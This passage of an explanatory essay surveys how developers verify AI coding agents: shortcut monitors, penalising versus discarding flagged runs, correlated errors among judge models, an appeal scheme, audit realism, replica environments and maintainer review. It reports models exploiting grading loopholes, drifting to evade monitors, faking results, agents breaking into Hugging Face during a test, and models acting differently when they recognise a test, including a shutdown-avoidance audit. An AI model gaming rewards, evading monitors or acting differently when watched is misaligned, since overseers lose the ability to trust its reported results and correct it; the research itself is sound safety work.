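| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed less often overall. A developer who compared only pass rates would have chosen the other model, even though about 42% of that model's passes involved a flagged shortcut.

However, a pass counts as clean if the monitor doesn't flag it, so, as with a cheating benchmark, a model may improve its figures by switching to shortcuts that nobody has listed. The monitor can also wrongly flag a run that opened a suspicious page but then worked out its own fix. A more independent test would block access to all outside solutions and check whether the 60.53% held up.

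Outsiders often can't check the process. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Penalising flagged runs or discarding them

A developer can lower the reward of a flagged attempt or leave the attempt out of training. Researchers compared the two options by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole that let the model interfere with its own grading. Without any countermeasure, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every training run, and the trained models exploited it in 79% of test answers.

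With a perfectly accurate monitor, both responses nearly eliminated the cheating, to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment with no loophole, which surprised the researchers.

They then made the monitor less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts at random. Penalising flagged answers still prevented cheating more reliably than discarding them, but it harmed coding ability more, because honest solutions sometimes lost their reward. Discarding a flagged answer teaches the model nothing about the shortcut, and any cheating the monitor misses becomes a larger share of the remaining answers. Across all the monitors tested, cheating rose above 20% in four training runs that discarded flagged answers and in one that penalised them.

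Cheating can still raise a model's average reward even if a monitor catches 90% of it. In these experiments, an answer received 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing, and the penalty for being caught cheating was 3. A cheating answer therefore received 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt that failed received only 0.5, so cheating had the higher average reward on problems too hard for the model. In one run, cheating became common. By the same calculation, a penalty above about 3.3 would have removed the advantage.

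The monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented cheating. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it left no cheating. The monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors left an average cheating rate of 15%. A judge model was right about half the time but caught most of the cheating. Penalties based on it also worked, though they reduced coding ability considerably. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied widely between them.

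Some models also showed signs of evading the monitor. In runs where cheating took hold despite monitoring by a probe or judge model, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge model was less accurate on long answers.

### What several judges can correct

Asking several judges is another way to avoid depending on one evaluator's weaknesses. If each judge's score contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the average of $J$ judges has variance

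$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula to separate the errors that averaging removes from the ones it leaves. With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and nine judges cut the variance to a ninth. With identical errors, $\rho$ is 1 and the other eight judges add nothing.

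Take the developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 patches, where true quality and a single judge's error vary equally:

| Judges | Correlation between errors | True quality of the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 1.27 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.09 |

A perfect judge would reach 1.54. At a correlation of 0.39, even 1,000 judges would reach only 1.30, because averaging can't remove the part of the error they share.

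Weaknesses that the judges share matter most when a model can exploit them. If a patch that disables a test fools only one of nine judges, the other eight lower its average score, but if it fools all nine, it gets the top score, just as it would from a single judge.

### How much language models' errors overlap

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. Dividing the number of judges, $J$, by $1+(J-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information, here about 2.2.

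The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, the panel would have scored about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, but with independent errors the expected number was less than one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

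The panel can still be useful to a developer who has no labelled examples, because finding the best judge requires them. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by the annotators' disagreement, explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of about 0.2, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

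Mixing strong and weak judges provided the most independent information but not always the best verdicts. A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%. Each difference amounts to fewer than a dozen pairs.

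Using judges from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors overlapped about as much across companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of judge, marketed as a decision model. The cause could be similar training, ambiguous criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

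### Training against a panel

Training with a panel of judges doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced it, especially when the models had been pretrained separately and not only fine-tuned separately. Some hacks still worked because every reward model made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator. But after long training, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

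In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced how one shared error can spread. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Models trained with lenient judges learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

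The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model had answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions about former states and refused to give 98% of the capitals it could give before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased most of the answers.

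A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, did almost the same damage. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two kinds of model trained on its votes refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The usual monitoring figures did not reveal the damage, because the models abstained about as often overall as models trained with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. But when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question and the mistake hardly spread.

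Here the developer could have done without judges. When the models were rewarded for giving the answer that most of their own samples from before training agreed on, they earned nearly the same true reward as when they were trained with an answer key. They then refused only about one in ten of the questions about capitals. This works for facts a model already mostly knows, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

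Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose five judges each give a patch 8 out of 10. It may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges overrate it by 3. The scores are the same either way, and Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone can't distinguish the two cases without further assumptions. An outside reference is needed to tell them apart. If that reference is a stronger judge, its own random errors look like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two references with independent errors, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact program and a judge from outside the panel.

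### Finding and mending a verifier's faults

Once someone finds bad work that the verifier accepts, they can repair the verifier. This can become a loop in which one model searches for such work and each confirmed case leads to a new check. An archive of past hacks helps because a model then has to find a new trick instead of reusing an old one.

A repair can also make a verifier worse. The invented test suite passed 45 of 50 correct patches and 15 of 50 wrong ones, which gave it a selection error of 0.20. A new check that catches 10 of those wrong patches but also rejects 3 of the correct ones would lower the error to 0.13. A different check that catches only 2 wrong patches and rejects 10 correct ones would raise it to 0.28. Anyone who tests repairs only on known hacks would approve both checks, because that test doesn't count the correct patches they reject.

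The Qwen Team repeatedly revised an agent that graded whole software projects. The agent had been testing individual functions without checking that the project ran from start to finish. It sometimes fixed the code before grading it or explained away failed tests. Rewriting its instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version added many more rules, and the share fell to 59.6%. The team chose among the versions using the same tasks it reports results for, so part of the best version's lead may be luck.

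A verifier can also look sound because nobody has stress-tested it. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested a verifier they had built for an agent that designs prediction models and explains its choices. When the agent claims that a piece of data is important, the verifier removes that data, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops. The basic score is the average drop per claim. If the agent makes eight claims, and two produce a drop of 0.04 each while the other six produce none, the score is 0.01. Deleting those six claims would raise the score to 0.04 without changing the model's design.

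To measure the pressure on the agent to game the verifier, Lee and colleagues divided the verifier's average contribution to the agent's objective by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. In the agent's normal configuration this ratio was below 0.09, so the absence of gaming was weak evidence about the verifier. Even when they raised the ratio above 40, the agent didn't learn to make fewer claims, although it could make fewer when told to. They attribute this largely to short runs and to feedback that didn't mention the number of claims.

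Letting the agent query the verifier before submitting had a clearer effect. On four of six datasets, the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. Its explanations became less faithful on data kept out of the search, though some of that decline may come from how the score treats small designs. The agent seems to have selected claims that would pass.

### Must the verifier keep changing?

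The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model improves, and that the verifier must evolve with the model it grades. In the training run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the rate of clean passes dropped sharply. This result supports using a monitor, but it is weaker evidence for continually updating the monitor's list, because the reported comparison is between having a monitor and having none.

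Taken literally, the claim is too broad. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, don't need new rules each time a model gets better at proving theorems. The claim is more convincing for software, where nobody can write down in advance everything users want.

The Qwen Team compares the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. But a verifier has no comparable supply of new patches already labelled as honest or dishonest. Without these labels, the verifier could drift towards strange readings of the instructions and reject good work. Or the verifier and the model it checks could settle on plausible tests and code that passes them, while both overlook part of the task.

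### A right to appeal

An agent may notice a fault in its task before anyone else does. In the pylint problem that OpenAI audited, the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. An agent given such a task can guess, give up or cheat, but it earns a reward only if it passes. Such faults may be common among the hardest tasks, since the Qwen Team found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks its model never solved.

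One proposal is to let the agent appeal against an impossible task or a faulty verifier. The appeal must contain either evidence that others can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or a precise question whose answer would let the work continue. A separate judge settles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to slower, more expensive judges, with a person as the last resort. If the task turns out to be impossible, the attempt doesn't count as a failure. If nobody can settle the appeal, the developer can leave the attempt out of training.

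An obvious danger is a flood of baseless appeals. Under the proposal, the agent therefore has to state the probability, $p$, that its appeal will succeed, and then receives a penalty called the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal has a 20% chance of success. Claiming 90% gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65, while claiming the true 20% gives 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, the lowest average possible.

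An agent could still avoid the penalty by never appealing. To counter this, the developer can ask it at random moments how likely an appeal is to succeed, and can include some tasks known to be impossible. The agent also loses reward if it thinks an appeal would succeed but hasn't made one. The random questions matter because a model might learn to recognise the planted tasks.

The Brier score rewards the agent for predicting the judge's decision, which may be wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects every appeal about a certain kind of fault, a well-calibrated agent will learn to give those appeals a low probability of success. The proposal has no experimental results yet, so it is also unclear how often agents would appeal honestly.

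Its deeper argument is that information about what people want is scarce. During training, a model can receive as many scores as the developer has the computing power to produce, and each one gives it more information about what the evaluator rewards. The evaluator depends on human judgments to learn what people want in unfamiliar cases, and those judgments remain few. Extra judges and appeals can make better use of them but can't replace them. Many current failures have a simpler cause, though. People already know that copying the answer is cheating, and a test suite misses it only because it doesn't check the record of how the model got the answer.

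Random audits are one way to use a limited number of human judgments. Suppose a shortcut gets past every automatic check, but a person would recognise it. If it occurs in 1% of runs, a review of 500 random runs has a 99% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs in one run in 10,000, the chance is only 5%. Training that rewards the shortcut will make it more common and therefore easier for an audit to find, but the model will have learned it by then.

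## Does a test closer to real use narrow the gap?

Auditing 500 random runs shows only what happened in those runs. If every run took place in an isolated copy of the project, the auditor can't tell whether a patch would break another package or confuse the people who use the software. Finding such faults takes a different *test environment*, the setting in which the assistant works and an evaluator grades the result.

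A coding assistant could face five settings, listed here from the furthest from real use to the closest:

| Setting | What it newly reveals | Money and delay | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions about code | What the assistant knows | Very cheap, almost instant | Exact, until the answers leak | Wrong answers harm nobody |
| Sandbox: an isolated copy of the project | Whether it can find the bug and write code that runs | Hundreds of dollars or more to build a task, minutes to run it | High, apart from flaky tests | Good, if the agent can't get out |
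| Working replica: an imitation of a whole system, with accounts and stored data | Whether its actions have the right effects on other screens and users | More to build, minutes to run | High, because the developer can reset the data | Good, because no real accounts are at stake |
| Real project: maintainers review the patch | Whether it fits the project's design and conventions | Expert time, hours or days | Low, because reviewers disagree and the code keeps changing | A bad patch may slip through |
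| Live deployment: people use the fixed software | Faults that appear late or in unusual uses | Months of follow-up | Very low | Users suffer from the mistakes |

The entries are typical, but there are exceptions. For example, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Realistic tasks also lose their value once models have seen the answers, which is partly why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

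Assistants are also harder to compare when the test is closer to real use. Any number of them can attempt the same bug in a sandbox, but a live project needs each bug fixed only once. The project lead would have to assign bugs to assistants at random, and include enough bugs for differences in difficulty to average out.

### A judge that operates the page

A screenshot of a web page can't show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a wrong address. The Qwen Team's static judges, which graded pages from code and screenshots, therefore had to guess at much of what a user would experience. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team describes an interactive judge that works in three stages:

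1. A planning model reads the task, the grading criteria and a description of the page. It then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
2. A program carries out the list in a live browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model scores the page against the criteria, using frames from the recording and the source code.

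Writing the whole list in advance is a compromise. An agent that looked at the screen before every click would cost more to run, and an early mistake could spoil every later step. But a fixed list can't adapt when the page behaves unexpectedly.

The Qwen Team trained models against this interactive judge and against two static ones, labelled visual and hybrid. The training curves show higher test scores and a stable output length with the interactive judge, whereas the static judges encouraged padding. Padding is rewarded less by the interactive judge because code that has no effect in the browser adds nothing to the recording. Some incentive to pad may remain, because this judge still sees the source code.

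In a related experiment, the team had a model build four versions of each page, used the interactive judge to select among them, and trained the model on the selected pages. Its score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 before this training to 84 after it. That comparison doesn't show how much better the interactive judge's choices were than a static judge's would have been.

When the judge operates the page, its choice of where to click can introduce error. On 300 tasks, the team repeated individual stages of the process five times and converted the scores to chess-style ratings. The ratings' standard deviation was less than 12 points, small enough to separate two models about 40 points apart. But when the planning model also received the grading checklist, both models' ratings rose by about 15 points. The increase probably came from clicks that reached more of the pages' features,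 since this step didn't improve the pages.

### What users' replies reveal

Users can notice problems that no prepared list of clicks would reveal. The Qwen Team collected conversations in which senior software engineers at its company used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model, Qwen-Plus, then labelled the attitude each engineer's reply showed towards what the assistant had just done. "No, revert it" counts as negative, and so can repeating a request in different words. The model had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and lean towards neutral when the meaning was unclear.

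The data cover 125,528 trajectories (complete records of a conversation and the assistant's actions), with 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

The approval rate calculated from these figures depends heavily on which replies are counted. About 15% of the replies that expressed an opinion were positive, but 80% of all replies contained no complaint. The 15% probably understates approval, because satisfied people often just move on to their next request. Some people may also move on without checking the work, so the 80% is probably too high. When Qwen-Plus labelled whole conversations, it counted 32.6% as full successes and 57.8% as partial ones.

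Complaints were more informative than silence, since Qwen-Plus was highly confident about 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the work, 21.1% concerned misunderstandings, and 6.3% concerned the assistant doing more than the engineer had asked, such as overwriting an old file. A test suite might never check for this last kind of problem.

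The Qwen Team used the labels to train models in two ways. The first trained the model to imitate the conversations but gave less weight to passages that engineers had rejected. Reducing their weight to 0.8 raised the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and ignoring the passages gave 37.2%. Even rejected work apparently contained much that was worth learning. The second method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected passages and towards approved ones. Compared with plain imitation, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal software benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

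However, these benchmark scores show that user feedback can improve a model's coding, but not whether the engineers would have been happier with the retrained assistant.

User approval is also a proxy, because it shows only that the work looked right to one person at one moment. If the person who reported the SymPy bug had tried CodeStory's patch, the error would have disappeared, and they might well have thanked the assistant. But the patch lets through imaginary coordinates, which would affect somebody else, perhaps months later.

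Optimising for approval could widen this gap, because users may thank a model that confidently claims success even when it has failed. The Qwen Team decided not to train a reward model on the feedback because a stronger coding model would learn to exploit it. However, the team's own method relies on Qwen-Plus to interpret the replies. Qwen-Plus rated 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable, but that figure comes from a single model rating messages it had labelled itself.

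### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Maintainers examine qualities that both test suites and users may miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's patches passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The developers had written those tests for their own solutions, and the agent never saw them. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that were ready to merge.

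| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about the core function but much less informative about everything else. Only four patches passed, so each accounts for 25 points in the last column, and small differences between the columns mean little.

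"None ready to merge" also leaves out how much repair the patches needed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. An assistant whose patches all fail review could therefore still save work. The estimate is rough because the reviewers hadn't written the original fixes, and it covers modifying the patch but not all the work of reviewing it. Both projects also have higher standards for documentation and testing than many private projects.

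In METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the projects' own maintainers reviewed patches from five AI models, covering 95 bugs in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. After adjustment for how strictly the maintainers judged human patches, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The tasks were much smaller than in the 2025 study, which may help to explain why more of the patches were acceptable. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 before.

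The adjustment divides each model's merge rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers merged human patches, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. Without the adjustment, the average difference between the test score and the merge rate would be 35 percentage points instead of 24.

Maintainers' fussiness over small details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models still scored only about half as high by this standard as they did on the tests.

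It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than merge rates, but when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The reasons for rejection did change. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that had failed the tests now passed but were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches were then better written.

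### Paid jobs and finished software

A mergeable patch is only part of what a customer pays for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents can complete freelance jobs like those on Upwork or Fiverr. According to IT Brew, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time a year ago, and top models from OpenAI and Anthropic now produce passable work about a fifth of the time. But agents can cheat even on realistic jobs. Mantas Mazeika, who works on the index, said that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

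Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several stages of software production. According to an MIT Sloan article, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Downloads are the closest of these three measures to showing that people find the software useful, while coding activity is the easiest to produce in bulk. A manager who counted only code would greatly overestimate the benefit. The smaller rise in releases doesn't prove that the extra code was bad, because review, design or a shortage of users could also hold back finished products.

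METR found a similar contrast in a trial published in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The benchmark score did not indicate a slowdown, though newer models may well give a different result.

### Building a replica

Training an agent on live websites would be realistic but impractical. An agent that practised booking hotel rooms would make real bookings, and nobody could undo them all before the next attempt. Sites also limit automated traffic. Because they keep their records private, a judge has to work from screenshots and may give credit to an agent that claims to have finished a booking that never went through.

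*Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, builds working replicas of such systems instead. Its pipeline turns the scenarios and tasks that an agent should learn into a specification and a list of claims that a program can check, then generates the application and its database. It repairs whatever fails the checks and confirms that an agent can complete the tasks through the interface.

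Because the researchers own the database, they can compare its contents before and after the agent acts. For a booking task, the right booking must appear among the changes. For a price lookup, the answer must match the stored figure, although $288 counts as a match for $287.62. A language model makes this final comparison, but it sees only the outcome and the correct reference, so the agent can't influence it with a persuasive account of its work.

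This grader still ignores changes beyond those the task requires, so that an agent doesn't fail for adding a star to an email it had to mark as read. By the same rule, an agent that made the right booking but also cancelled another guest's would apparently pass.

A replica doesn't need every feature of the original. Pandya and colleagues call a replica deep if it supports every step of the tasks it is meant to teach and stores results precisely enough to check. For instance, a message must reach its recipient, and an early choice must limit later ones. A booking system with many pages is still shallow if it has no way to set the number of guests.

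Training on shallow replicas of websites lowered a model's accuracy on live sites from 80% to 75%, while training on deep replicas of the same kinds of site raised it from 80% to 85% in one comparison and from 48% to 65% in another. Fixing the faults in a single replica raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

The replicas' calendars and listings never change, which is unrealistic but deliberate, so that a task means the same thing on every attempt. An agent might therefore learn nothing about coping with a page that has been redesigned overnight.

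### When a model recognises a test

A test that imitates real use can exercise the right skills and still be recognisable as a test. This matters if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10% otherwise, including in real use. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured cheating rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, less than a third of the real rate. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

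Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, an automated auditing agent that sets up a scenario for another model, including its instructions, tools and code, and observes what the model does. To measure realism, they showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit transcript for the real one. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

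In 50 audits, a model had to fix code that could not pass an impossible test, and was told not to change the tests. When the auditor invented all the materials, the realism win rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor genuine instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. The audits may also still have been too easy to recognise, since the judge identified them correctly in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in.

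Better materials helped much less when the scenario was strange. In one audit, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Genuine materials alone left the realism win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Realism is therefore hardest to achieve for rare and dangerous situations, which are also the hardest to study in live use.

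The measure depends on what the judge compares the audits with. One comparison set contained 25 of the first author's coding sessions, and the other combined 30 transcripts of coding and chat. An audit that looks realistic beside one programmer's sessions might stand out beside sessions from another company.

### Refitting a reward model on real outcomes

Developers don't have to observe every outcome to benefit from real use. They can observe a small share and use it to keep correcting a cheap score during training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to write short Python programs. They trained it for 400 steps in four runs that differed only in the reward:

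- *Frozen*: a simple reward model predicted a program's test result from features of its code. The researchers fitted it once, to 1,600 programs they had already run.
- *Refitted on outcomes*: every 25 steps, they ran 10% of the latest programs and refitted the same reward model to include the results.
- *Refitted on a judge's labels*: they refitted it equally often and on as many programs, but a language model estimated the results.
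- *Full execution*: they ran every program and used its actual test result as the reward.

They recorded the actual test results in all four runs, even where these did not affect the reward.

| Reward | Final reward | Final test result | Best test result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on outcomes | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
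| Full execution | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The run with the highest reward ended with the worst programs, which had shrunk to useless fragments of about 17 tokens. Refitting on outcomes kept 86% of the result from full execution while running about a tenth as many programs. The judge's labels helped less because they were off by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

All four runs finished well below their best result, including the one with a perfect reward, so a faulty reward doesn't necessarily explain the whole decline in the other three. Part of the drop may be illusory, because the best of many noisy readings is usually partly luck. Reddy M and Karmakar also report only one run of each kind, with a small model and a deliberately crude reward model.

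The "real outcomes" in this experiment are test results, which are only the proxy when the target is a fix that maintainers would keep. Applying the method to that target would mean sending maintainers a tenth of the patches to review. For 10,000 patches at $50 a review, this would cost $50,000, and the next refit would miss faults that take months to appear.

The results did not meet one of the success criteria the researchers had set in advance. They expected the reward model's errors on newly run programs to be largest when the gap between reward and test results was widest, so that developers could use the errors to decide when to run more programs. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the errors and the gap, but over 15 refits it was only 0.06. Refitting reduced the damage, but the size of the errors was almost useless for judging how much damage there was.

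How a developer uses the outcomes also matters. In a separate experiment, showing a judge model a list of its past mistakes increased its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. A small trained model that combined the judge's score with features of the code reduced the error to 0.146.

It isn't clear which outcomes are most worth collecting. In artificial programming puzzles, the verifier improved more from 300 results for programs it had selected than from 3,000 results for random programs. On real code, this advantage disappeared, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

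### Soundness under selection

Reddy M and Karmakar also propose a way to measure how well a verifier withstands selection. A verifier picks one of $N$ candidates, and the developer compares its true score, $G$, with that of the best candidate available:

$$\text{Snd@}N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G(\text{the verifier's choice})]}{\mathbb{E}[G(\text{the best candidate})]}$$

A perfect verifier scores 1 for every $N$. The hypothetical judge that gave top marks to the 1% of patches that disabled a test would score about 0.85 when choosing from 10 patches and 0.11 when choosing from 100, a drop that an accuracy of 99% does not reveal.

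However, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to the true quality of every patch would raise the ratio from 0.11 to 0.37 without changing any of the judge's choices. The ratio therefore makes most sense when zero means a candidate is worthless, as it does for a program that passes no tests.

The researchers used it to test two Claude models as judges of short Python programs. For the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, soundness fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32. For Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be due to chance. They left out about half of the problems because every candidate had the same test result, so any choice would have been equally good.

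The judge, Haiku 4.5, overrated some code that wasn't written to deceive it. Among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, the one it overrated most had a score 0.53 too high on average. When the researchers told a model to write code that would fool the judge, most of the code was correct, and the judge underrated it.

### Changing the judge or the setting

A project lead who wants a more realistic test of bug fixes can change the judge, the setting or both. Suppose 20 bad patches pass the tests in a sandbox:

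- Eight have faults that a maintainer would notice but the tests would miss, such as a disabled check.
- Five fail only when the real project's tests run them alongside other software that the sandbox left out.
- Four have faults that either a maintainer or the real project's tests would catch.
- Three look fine to everyone until months later.

The table shows how many bad patches would get through, if maintainers review only the patches that pass the tests:

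| | Sandbox | Real project |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20 | 11: removes clashes with other software |
| Tests and maintainer review | 8: removes disabled checks and poor design | 3: only the late faults remain |

Maintainer review catches 12 bad patches and the real project's tests catch 9. Four patches fail both, so together they catch 17. If running the tests costs much less than an expert's time, it may make sense to run them first and have maintainers review only the patches that pass.

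Both changes can also cause good patches to fail. A maintainer may reject acceptable work, and the real project's tests may fail because of someone else's mistake.

METR's 2026 study covers only the left-hand column. The maintainers reviewed the patches in private copies of old versions of the projects, without the usual automatic checks. The 24-point gap therefore reflects a change of judge and excludes any faults that would have appeared only when the patches ran in the live projects.
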